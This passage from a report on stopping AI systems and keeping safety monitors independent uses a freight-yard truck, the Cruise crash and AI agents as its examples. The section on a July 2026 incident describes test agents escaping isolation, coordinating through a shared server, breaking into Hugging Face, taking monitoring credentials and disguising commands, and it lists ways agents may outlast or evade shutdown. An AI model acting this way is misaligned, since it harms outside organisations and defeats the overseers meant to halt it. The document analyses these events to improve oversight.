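The stop command's path is a harder problem. The truck needs 4 m to stop from 4 m/s, so if a person is 5 m ahead, the command can be delayed by at most a quarter of a second. A faulty planner that floods the network with messages could delay it for longer. If the network runs through the planner's computer, a crash there could cut off the path. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 robot standard requires countermeasures against messages that arrive corrupted, late or disguised as something else. These measures help a receiver reject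 bad messages, but they can't deliver a stop command that has been lost.

Running by permission would solve much of this using the same cable. If the brakes stay off only while fresh all-clear messages arrive from the brake unit, a flooded or broken network stops the truck. The planner can still cause a stop, but it can't prevent one unless it forges the all-clear. Sequence numbers and checksums catch accidental errors, but a program that knows the format can produce valid ones, so preventing forgery requires cryptographic authentication or a separate wire. The truck also keeps moving while the system waits for a missing message. With the humanoid's limit of 192 milliseconds, it would cover 0.77 m of its spare metre before the brakes came on.

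Another problem is that the stop command only applies the brakes, so the planner may keep driving the motor against them. If the motor halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 8 m. The stop command therefore also has to cut power to the motor and halt anything else that could hurt someone, such as a powered lift for the trailer.

A hard-wired relay meets these requirements with much less to verify. The brake unit holds the relay closed, and the relay supplies power to the drive motor and to the mechanism that holds off the spring-applied brakes. When the relay opens, the motor loses power and the brakes go on, no matter what commands the planner sends.

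The relay must then stay open until someone resets it. Otherwise, if the person bends down below the sensor's view, the brake unit will detect a clear path and release the brakes, and the planner, which never detected anyone, will drive on. The reset can't be a network message, because the planner could send it. It should be a switch that somebody operates within sight of the truck, and operating it should allow a restart but not trigger one.

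At the middle setting in the earlier example, the brake unit trips about 120 times a year, so somebody has to walk over and reset it a little more than twice a week. At the sensitive setting, resets would be needed nearly three times a day, and staff who reset the truck that often may stop checking the path before doing so.

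## Choosing the safe state and reaching it in time

Cutting the power and applying the brakes works for the yard truck because a parked truck puts hardly anyone at risk. A stamping press can also simply be stopped, since its slide can't crush anyone once it has halted, and it can stay halted for as long as the staff like. An aircraft in flight can't safely shut off its engines, because without thrust it starts to come down. If a patient can't breathe unaided, switching off the ventilator could kill them within minutes, so its safe state might be to deliver breaths at a fixed, simple rate while an alarm calls staff who can take over by hand.

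The press only makes parts, and nobody gets hurt if production stops. The aircraft and the ventilator protect people from a danger that returns as soon as the machines stop. Designers therefore have to ask what a machine protects people from while it runs, as well as what harm it could do them. Stopping the press can still do harm if the slide has already trapped a hand, because keeping the slide in place prolongs the injury.

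### Fail-safe, fail-operational and degraded

A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when something fails, usually by switching off. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a failure, usually because a second unit takes over. In degraded operation, the system carries on with less speed, range or functionality than normal.

The choice of safe state affects how much the safety control entity has to do. On a fail-safe machine, it may only need to cut the power. On a fail-operational machine, it needs something to hand control to, such as a backup controller, and the backup's own failures then count towards the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

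A single vehicle can use several of these responses. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023. A filing by Cruise (2024) with California's utilities regulator includes the company's scale of five "degraded states":

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A benign malfunction | Works normally for the rest of the shift |
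| DS2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns to base |
| DS3 | A malfunction that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the secondary system, steering clear of places such as intersections |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

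As the car loses more of its abilities, it stops in less safe places. Stopping in the middle of a lane is the last resort because it requires the fewest working abilities, even though other traffic may hit the car.

The last three responses all aim for what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a term from J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation by the engineering body SAE International. It means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. As the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available, and J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope. A car can therefore reach a minimal risk condition without reaching a safe state, which requires the remaining risk to be acceptably low.

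Cruise's scale also measures only the car's condition, so a car in perfect working order does not count as degraded, even if something is lying in front of it or underneath it.

### The time budget

A safe state only helps if the system gets there in time. The entity has to detect the danger, decide on a response and carry it out before the hazard turns into harm:

detection time + decision time + actuation time < time until harm

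Actuation lasts until the system is in the safe state. For the yard truck, it lasts until the wheels have stopped, well after the brakes come on.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses a similar limit. Its fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The mechanism has to detect the fault and react within that interval. If the vehicle can't reach a lasting safe state in that time, the standard allows temporary emergency operation that keeps people safe until the vehicle reaches one.

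This interval starts with a fault, such as a broken wire or a corrupted memory cell. But a learned planner can steer a vehicle at a person even when every component is working. For an AI function, the interval has to start when the output becomes dangerous, and engineers may find that moment much harder to identify than the moment a wire breaks.

The yard truck shows how the budget works out in metres. Suppose the truck is moving at 4 m/s, and 0.5 seconds pass between a person coming into the sensor's view and the brakes starting to bite. The truck then slows at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is

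v × t + v² / (2a) = 4 × 0.5 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 2 + 4 = 6 m

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. The truck covers a third of this distance before it has slowed at all. The table shows what happens to a person standing 6 m ahead if the entity is slower or the ground is wet.

| Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 6 m | 0 |
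| 0.75 s | 2 m/s² | 7 m | 2 m/s |
| 1 s | 2 m/s² | 8 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 2 m/s² | 10 m | 4 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1 m/s² (wet) | 10 m | 2.8 m/s |

A further quarter-second of delay means the truck hits the person at half its full speed instead of stopping just short of them, because a braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last part of the stopping distance. If the entity is a person with a stop button, the delay could easily be 1.5 seconds, and the truck would then reach the person in its path before the brakes had begun to slow it.

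The budget also limits how far designers can reduce false trips. Suppose the brake unit takes ten readings a second. If it waits for three more readings before braking, it will brake for fewer drifting plastic sheets, but every genuine stop will take 0.3 seconds and 1.2 m longer.

If the designers can't make the entity faster, they can slow the truck down. The same unit stops the truck in 2 m at 2 m/s, compared with 6 m at 4 m/s. Where parked trailers hide people until the truck is 3 m away, it has to stay below about 2.6 m/s. The entity can enforce that limit using a speed sensor and data on where the trailers are parked.

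These figures assume the person stands still. The truck takes 2.5 seconds to stop in the original case, and somebody walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 3.75 m in that time, so the sensor has to detect them almost 10 m away.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9.29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk in central San Francisco at about 22 mph (35 km/h), without braking first. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. It stood still for about 0.05 seconds, then set off again to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

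Most of what the public knows about these seconds comes from an external investigation included in Cruise's filing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Neither was fully independent. Cruise hired Exponent, and Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Exponent's published analysis is also heavily redacted. Koopman, who combined the two timelines, recommends assuming that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light, which would make the findings unfavourable to Cruise the most trustworthy.

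Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the first impact. At that point the pedestrian had only just landed in the lane, and the car was 6.55 m from the point of impact. An entity that waited for a person to appear in the lane would therefore have had no time to detect her and decide to brake. The car actually sent its brake command 0.25 seconds before contact and slowed by only 0.5 mph.

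The Nissan's collision with the pedestrian could have triggered braking earlier. It happened 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, which would have left about 2.1 seconds to detect the collision and decide to brake. The Cruise car was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its software checked only whether other road users would get in the car's way, not whether they might hit each other. Exponent's summary says that the car might not have avoided the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds.

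The choice of safe state caused the second movement. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes a Collision Detection Subsystem that detected collisions and selected the car's response. In some cases the car would stay stopped, but in many it would pull over. The subsystem was part of the driving system, so it was not an independent safety control entity, but any entity in its place would have had to select between stopping and pulling over.

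According to Exponent, the subsystem got the choice wrong in these steps:

1. It detected the impact and looked up where the object had been just before.
2. The car's lidar (laser distance sensors) had a view of little more than the pedestrian's raised leg, so the subsystem placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
3. A side impact called for pulling over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have called for an emergency stop.
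4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it moved off to find a better place.

Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Every component worked as designed, so a safety control entity that monitored only for faults would have detected nothing.

A crude measurement, wheel rotation, eventually ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body was holding back the car, and about 3.8 seconds after first contact the left front wheel began to spin. Two seconds later, a mismatch between the rotation of the left rear wheel and the others put the car into a degraded state, and it came to rest after another three seconds. Without this, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m), as Koopman notes from the investigation. The wheel sensors showed that the car wasn't moving as it should, though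 not that a person was involved. The left side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software failed to classify or track them.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a further analysis of the same events, adds that the car requested guidance from Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. The request didn't help because the car didn't wait for an answer. Fortune (2024) reports that the first three-second video reached the staff's screens after the car had begun to pull over.

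To pull over safely, a safety control entity would have needed to establish that the person was clear of the car, including the space underneath, which the sensors covered badly. Koopman argues that a car must not move after a crash unless the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous. The entity would also have needed a correct map to determine whether moving would help.

The car would have needed much less information to stay where it was. The software already treated any struck object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. A rule keeping the car stopped after such a collision until a human cleared it to move would not have required the software to judge where the person was. The rule would lead to more blocked lanes, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxi strandings may have led Cruise's designers to favour moving the car. He still thinks a brief wait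 for remote staff would have been justified. The staff might have made the right decision, since one of them reportedly described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, although the investigators could not verify this.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, records the company's statement that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise had shut down its business by the time the investigation closed.

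### When the safe state depends on the situation

A car that has stopped on a railway line shouldn't stay there, and braking can also be harmful. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automatic emergency braking as its main example and notes that braking at the wrong moment might itself cause severe harm. Cruise later recalled up to 1,194 vehicles because, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), their software could brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. A false trip delays the yard truck, but on a public road it can cause a collision.

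Rueß and Burton write the requirement for emergency braking as

EB(S) ⊆ S

S is the set of situations that the designers know to be safe, and EB(S) is the set of situations that can result when emergency braking starts from one of them. The formula requires every result to also lie in S. Engineers can try to prove this for any manoeuvre, but the proof covers only manoeuvres that start in S. Pulling over may well satisfy the condition after a real side impact, but the Cruise car's software had misidentified its situation, so such a proof would not have protected the pedestrian.

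An entity that has to identify its situation before it acts is harder to verify. Suppose a railway siding crosses the freight yard. The brake unit can no longer just stop the truck, because a truck on the rails may have to keep going. It has to establish whether the truck is on the crossing, whether a train is coming and whether anyone is in front of the truck. These three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations to test, and there is no good response to the one with the truck on the crossing, a train coming and a person in front of the truck.

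Each fact also comes from a measurement that can be wrong. If each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 97% of the time (0.99³ ≈ 0.97). Some errors will not change the response, but in the worst case measurement errors alone would give a PFD of 0.03, three times that of the entire original chain.

Designers can avoid much of this by removing the situations in which stopping is dangerous. If the truck may enter the crossing only when no train is due and there is room to clear it on the other side, the brake unit can again have just one response. The yard loses some throughput, and somebody still has to verify the entry check, but the truck can make that check while stopped, with time to spare. A person could still step out in front of the truck while it is on the rails, so the yard would also need a way to hold trains until the truck is off the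 crossing.

Choosing a safe state is harder for aircraft and for road vehicles in mixed traffic. Their designers can at least rank the possible responses in advance and require stronger evidence for some than for others. A car that has just hit something, for example, should stay still unless there is strong evidence that moving is safe.

### The defence view that halting can be the hazard

Military engineers often object to stopping as a default. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) accept that many civilian systems should halt when they are outside validated conditions. They argue that in defence and crisis management, continuing in a degraded state is often better because inaction can itself be a mission failure. They say some systems, particularly crewed aircraft, may need to be fail-operational because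 a loss of function could be catastrophic.

Halting a system can endanger people, or it can merely leave a mission unfinished. If a driverless vehicle carrying wounded soldiers halts under fire, the halt endangers them, and the safe state may be to keep driving on a damaged sensor. If a survey drone lands early, the army loses a survey. Keeping the drone in the air accepts more risk to finish the job, which may be a reasonable choice for a commander but is not a safety argument. The white paper doesn't separate these two situations, and the case for overriding a halt is much stronger for the vehicle.

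Sofia and colleagues want systems to adjust how much risk they accept while running, and to switch between modes for before, during and after a mission. A safety control entity for such a system would need different triggers in each mode. A fault that should keep a vehicle in its depot might not justify stopping it halfway across a bridge under attack. Someone also has to control the switch between modes, because an AI function that could switch itself to mission mode could relax its own supervision. The white paper presents these transitions as a requirement for future architectures but reports no test of them. It also says that existing certification frameworks assume deterministic systems, so a developer would have no established way to certify an entity built around a learned component.

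If a fleet's vehicles can move only while they receive permission over a radio link, an enemy can halt them all at once, wherever they are, by jamming the link. Sofia and colleagues say that autonomous systems must be able to abort a mission on their own when communications fail, while humans keep authority over lethal force. A drone could abort by landing, circling or flying home, but each can be the wrong choice in some places. The entity that chooses has to be on board, because the drone couldn't reach a remote one when communications failed.

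## Stopping AI agents that act through software

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or sending an email, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model for the next step. The agent has no motor or brakes that could be used to stop it. It acts through computer accounts and other organisations' services, often from several machines at once, so ending the original program may not end the activity.

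### What a halt has to reach

Suppose the company that runs the freight yard also uses an agent to book lorries from outside carriers. One evening the agent misreads an order and starts booking hundreds of lorries that nobody needs. A member of staff closes the program. That ends the running process on one machine, but other things may carry on:

- **Copies.** The agent may have started more instances of itself to share the work, or left a script that runs every hour.
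- **Credentials.** Passwords and access tokens work until they expire or somebody revokes them, and any surviving copy can use them.
- **Network access.** A copy can keep contacting carriers as long as its machine has a connection.
- **Tasks already started elsewhere.** The carriers have the bookings, and their own systems will send the lorries in the morning.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from other industries to a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. It lists ways a correct stop command can still fail. Child processes may keep running after the parent stops, a cached credential may keep working after permissions change, and automated systems may have picked up harmful output before the command arrived. Some shutdown procedures also need the agent's cooperation, so an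 unresponsive agent can delay them indefinitely. These are possible failures that the team did not observe. The team modelled a generic company from public documents, and a language model generated about 250 scenarios, which a second instance of it sorted into types.

The list also includes halts that do damage. A stop may interrupt an operation between deleting old records and writing new ones, or leave shared files locked. The booking agent is therefore in a safe state only after it has stopped and somebody has revoked its credentials and either cancelled or accepted every open booking.

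No single organisation can do all of this. The developer trains the model and often runs it on its own servers. The deployer, here the freight company, sets the agent to work. Platforms provide the machines the agent runs on and the services it uses, including the carriers' booking sites.

| What the halt must reach | Developer | Deployer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running process | Can refuse further requests to the model, if it hosts the model | Can end the program | Cloud host can shut down the machine |
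| Copies | Can block the account they share | Can end the ones it knows about | Cloud host can end everything under the deployer's account |
| Credentials | Can revoke access to the model | Can revoke those it issued | Each service can revoke access to itself |
| Network access | Usually has no control | Can disconnect its own machines | Cloud host can disconnect the machines it rents out |
| Tasks started elsewhere | Usually has no control | Can request cancellation | The service running the task can cancel it |

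The developer's cut-off has the widest effect, because no copy of the agent can plan another step without the model. But it doesn't stop the hourly script, which runs without the model. The developer also can't cut off a model that the deployer has downloaded and runs on its own machines. Only the carriers can cancel the lorries, and they have no reason to until the freight company tells them which bookings are wrong. The company therefore needs to keep a record of the agent's credentials and outside tasks where the agent cannot edit it.

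### Stops outside the agent's reasoning loop

A system is interruptible if it can be halted safely. For an agent, this requires a stop mechanism outside its reasoning loop and a range of responses, from throttling (slowing the agent down) to termination.

A stop inside the agent's loop is a message, such as a user typing "stop", and it works only if the model reads the message, interprets it correctly and ranks it above the task. Carlucci and colleagues therefore treat chat commands and killing the instance as separate control actions. One of their unsafe cases is an agent that keeps writing code after a stop command, which could happen because its training favours finishing the task. A stop outside the loop acts on the process, the machine or the account, like the relay on the yard truck, which cuts the motor's power regardless of what the planner does.

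For the booking agent, the steps might be:

1. Throttle it to a few actions a minute.
2. Remove its permission to book or pay, but let it keep reading emails.
3. Suspend the process with its memory intact, so that staff can inspect it and perhaps resume it.
4. End the process and all copies, revoke the credentials and cut the network connection.

A false trip does less harm when it triggers only an early step, so the company can set a much more sensitive threshold for throttling than for termination. But staff shouldn't have to work through the steps in order. Carlucci and colleagues also list the possibility that an agent detects a termination signal and acts before the shutdown finishes. If staff suspect that an agent is working against them, it makes more sense to cut its network access and credentials at once than to throttle it first, which it might notice.

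### Oversight faster than the agent

The time budget from the previous section applies to software too, though the distances are now numbers of actions. Carlucci and colleagues require that the oversight system detect and intervene faster than the agent can complete any safety-relevant action. They take a review delay of about 30 minutes from OpenAI's description of how it monitors its internal coding agents. The number of actions an agent gets through before anyone can intervene is

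actions per minute × minutes until intervention

An agent that acts 30 times a minute takes 900 actions in half an hour. If oversight cannot be made faster, Carlucci and colleagues propose throttling the agent or buffering its outputs, which means holding them until oversight catches up.

With throttling alone, the company would have to slow the agent down by a factor of 90 to keep it to 10 actions per half-hour, and a clerk might then be quicker. Buffering can be limited to irreversible actions, such as paying a deposit. If these make up 1% of the agent's actions, 9 of the 900 have to wait and the other 891 can go ahead. The delay has to be at least as long as the oversight takes to respond. It also has to lengthen when reviewers fall behind, so the system must measure its own response time.

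When the delay runs out, it is again safer to require approval for the payment than to let it go through unless someone stops it. If the payment waits for approval, a broken monitor or an absent reviewer only stops the bookings.

The weakest part of selective buffering is that someone must sort the actions correctly in advance. For example, hundreds of agents can coordinate through small files saved to a shared server, even though saving each file looks harmless and reversible.

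The study also covers cases where oversight was too slow to prevent harm. The company should then halt the agent, audit everything it did in the period, repair the damage and change the design before restarting. A related constraint forbids any dependency that prevents a safe shutdown. For example, if the freight company has laid off everyone who can book a lorry by hand, its staff will hesitate to stop the agent even when they can.

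Someone also needs the authority to intervene. In the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, Carlucci and colleagues found a named officer who can approve early internal deployment of a model, but no one named as having the power to pause or restrict a model. They note that someone may hold that power without being named in public documents.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages and used it as a message board.

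METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. It reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

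The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of who noticed what, and when, is largely the company's own. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team observed both |
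| 27 June | Probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test run, and on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | Found that agents had taken control of the server, rebuilt it, revoked credentials and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Did not detect it |
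| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | Connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and blocked the test from running |
| 23–29 July | | Shut down the remaining uses of the model family and locked away its weights |

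About three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first extraction of internal data from Hugging Face. That is far longer than the time available in the yard truck case, and even a slow human response would have come in time.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June its responders knew which test was responsible and judged that it could continue. By 5 July they knew that agents had taken over the server, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the response did not realise that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. Another team had seen the message board in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals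 could have triggered an earlier response. People had received the information and did not treat it as a reason to stop, so better sensors would not have been enough.

OpenAI also did not interrupt the attack itself. METR found that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why so many ended together. OpenAI learned of its involvement only on 20 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had already been revoked.

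In the 19 July response, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also created an administrator account, which responders deleted more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

Responders then had to do more than end the processes. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and terminated six workloads that agents had started. OpenAI also cut back the test environment's network access. By 23 July staff reported that everything using the model family was shut down, but on 29 July they shut down another copy they had since found. OpenAI needed ten days to complete the halt even though it was the developer, the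 deployer and, for its own machines, the platform. It still had to rely on other companies to deal with whatever the agents had left on those companies' systems.

The agents did not reliably restrain themselves. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents also ignored requests from other agents to pause. This is direct evidence for keeping the stop mechanism outside the agents' reasoning loop, since an agent that reaches the right conclusion can be persuaded to abandon it.

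The agents' transcripts were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents disguised some of their commands, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements may be true if the monitors use a separate record, and that separation would then be an important safeguard.

### What OpenAI changed

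OpenAI tightened network isolation and extended automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning to training and testing. It also changed the rules for stopping:

- The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of surfacing concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour.
- If those paged cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
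- New tools, still in development in August, are to halt test runs across the company by workload, agent type or task.
- OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

The second rule is probably the most important because it makes uncertainty a reason to pause, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. On 19 July, pausing the runs within half an hour of the alert would have halted them by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

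The rule will also cause false trips. Carlucci and colleagues report that OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, or nearly seven a day. Applying the 30-minute rule to all of them would mean frequent pauses or hurried decisions to dismiss alerts as false. OpenAI sends round-the-clock pages only for the most severe alerts. This keeps the number of pages down, but it means the safeguard would work for an alert like the one on 27 June only if that alert were rated severe enough.

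OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its detection methods using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different.

### Who may stop an agent, and on what evidence

Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop is an institutional practice as well as a technical device. Perez separates the questions of what can technically be interrupted, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies interrupting it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

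Even the simplest stop can fail because nobody uses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use, and he died ten days later.

According to Perez, process plants are harder to stop than escalators because they must be shut down in sequence, and railways are harder still because stopping one train affects others. AI agents are even harder to stop because several organisations each control part of the system, activity may continue elsewhere after a local stop, and the system may work around attempts to halt it.

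A stop by the developer can also affect more users than intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and full access did not return until 1 July. The order relied on export-control powers rather than any law about stopping AI.

Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, using a protocol fixed in advance, to find out how often harmful AI is stopped. He retained 1,213 incidents and found no stop in roughly 80% of them, or about 970. Including the excluded incidents would not change this share much. It would be about 69% if all of them had involved a stop and about 83% if none had.

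The larger problem is that a collection of harms leaves out the stops that worked in time. Suppose there were 10,000 demands, and in 9,000 of them somebody stopped the system before it did any harm. If 800 of the remaining 1,000 involved no stop, the incident records would show a failure rate of 80%, although the true PFD was only 8%. Perez's figure therefore describes only recorded harms and can't establish how reliable stop mechanisms are in general.

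Using two models from different laboratories guards against the quirks of either model but not against gaps in the incident reports. If a company switched a system off and no report mentioned it, both models would probably record no stop. Judging whether a stop would have been possible is even harder, because it requires technical details that public accounts often omit.

Perez found that when a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and mostly technical capacity in cases involving physical harm or agentic systems. The total of 1,213 incidents lends little support to the finding about agents, which depends on how many of those incidents involved them. The finding suggests that new legal powers over agents will achieve little unless somebody first builds the means to use them. The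 events of 27 June don't fit either category well, because OpenAI's responders apparently had both the authority and the means to stop the run, but no rule for judging whether the evidence was sufficient.

Perez's claim about the law is better supported because it relies on legal texts rather than a reconstruction of events. He surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume. General powers such as export controls can fill some of the gap, as they did in June, but they were designed for other purposes.

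He proposes that developers, deployers and platforms have a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system wherever it can be halted. Authorities would also get emergency powers to order a halt at the infrastructure level, and supervisors and independent evaluators would get enforceable access to the evidence needed for a stop. A second set of measures would provide safeguards in case a stop fails.

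Legal orders are slower than software, so emergency powers alone would rarely stop an agent mid-action. They would work better with an enforced delay before irreversible actions, which would give people time to use whatever authority they have. Such a delay would not have helped on 27 June unless somebody had also been willing to act during it.

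## What independence requires

A safety control entity can be fast and powerful enough and still fail, either because the AI function interferes with it or because whatever misleads the function also misleads the entity. Access to a monitoring tool's credentials, which OpenAI's agents had in July 2026, may be enough to blind the tool or switch it off.

*ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from the engineering-software company Ansys, gives two senses of "independence" in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. The term can mean that two elements have no dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement, or that the parties doing a piece of work are organisationally separate. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* explains that failures are dependent if the chance of both happening is not the product of their individual chances. Suppose the yard truck's planner is faulty during 1 hour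 in 10,000 and the brake unit during 1 hour in 1,000. Independent faults would overlap in 1 hour in 10 million. If the yard's records show much more overlap than that, the faults are probably dependent.

### Interference and common causes

Dependent failures come in only two kinds, as exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* explains. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. For example, if the planner and the brake check run on the same computer, the planner might use up the memory and crash the brake check. The other kind is a common-cause failure, such as fog impairing both the planner and the brake unit.

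ISO 26262 defines "freedom from interference" as the absence of cascading failures that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement (quoted in Haworth, 2017, *A question about ISO26262*). Engineers can achieve this on a shared computer by giving the brake check its own protected memory and guaranteed processor time. These measures don't prevent failures from a common cause such as fog, so a supplier who has shown freedom from interference has not yet shown independence.

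Putting a safety control entity in a separate box does not guarantee its independence either, because separate channels can fail from a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* quotes the IEC 61508 definition, under which such a failure affects "two or more separate channels".

### What the planner and the brake unit must not share

Each row of the table gives one failure that separation would prevent on the yard truck.

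| Shared item | Failure that separation prevents |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Mud on the only distance sensor hides a pedestrian from both |
| Power supply | The planner's computer overloads the supply, and the brake unit restarts while the truck is moving |
| Processor and memory | The planner takes all the processor time, so the brake check runs too late |
| Communication path | A faulty network switch keeps sending both of them an old distance reading |
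| Code and libraries | A bug in a shared conversion routine makes every distance 10% too long |
| Training data | Neither has learned from images of people in wheelchairs |
| Requirements | The specification assumes that people stand upright, so neither team plans for a mechanic kneeling beside a trailer |
| Developers and managers | An engineer who doesn't know that rain halves the truck's braking puts the dry-weather figure into both |

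Engineers can use a wiring diagram to check for shared sensors or power supplies. Shared training data or assumptions are harder to find, because two teams may have bought the same dataset or learned from the same textbook without knowing it.

Sharing a component between the planner and the brake unit is dangerous only if one cause can both make the planner dangerous and stop the brake unit from responding. Spring-applied brakes engage when power is lost, so a flat battery stops the truck, and a second battery would add little safety. However, a brief voltage dip in the same battery might leave the motor running while the brake unit restarts, so it needs a separate remedy.

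Two units that share no parts can also fail together because they are alike. The first Ariane 5 rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure a launcher's position and movement. One was active and the other was on standby, but their hardware and software were identical. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that both failed at the same time on 4 June 1996, and that the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. A duplicate protects against a part wearing out in one unit, but not against an input that the software in both units handles wrongly.

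To decide what to change, engineers distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever exposes both elements to that cause. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, covers both. On the yard truck, fog is a root cause, and the coupling factor is that both sensors rely on light. Nobody can keep fog out of the yard, but the builders can remove the coupling by giving the brake unit a radar, which works much better in fog. Radar has its own weaknesses, which are acceptable as long as they don't coincide with the camera's.

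### How much a shared cause costs

Suppose a much better planner issues a dangerous command only 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours. The brake unit misses 1 demand in 1,000, and for simplicity every missed demand leads to harm. If the failures are independent, harm follows

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ times an hour

That is about once in 1,100 years of continuous driving.

Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous commands have a cause, such as fog, that also blinds the brake unit. The unit misses all of those, and still misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

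10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour

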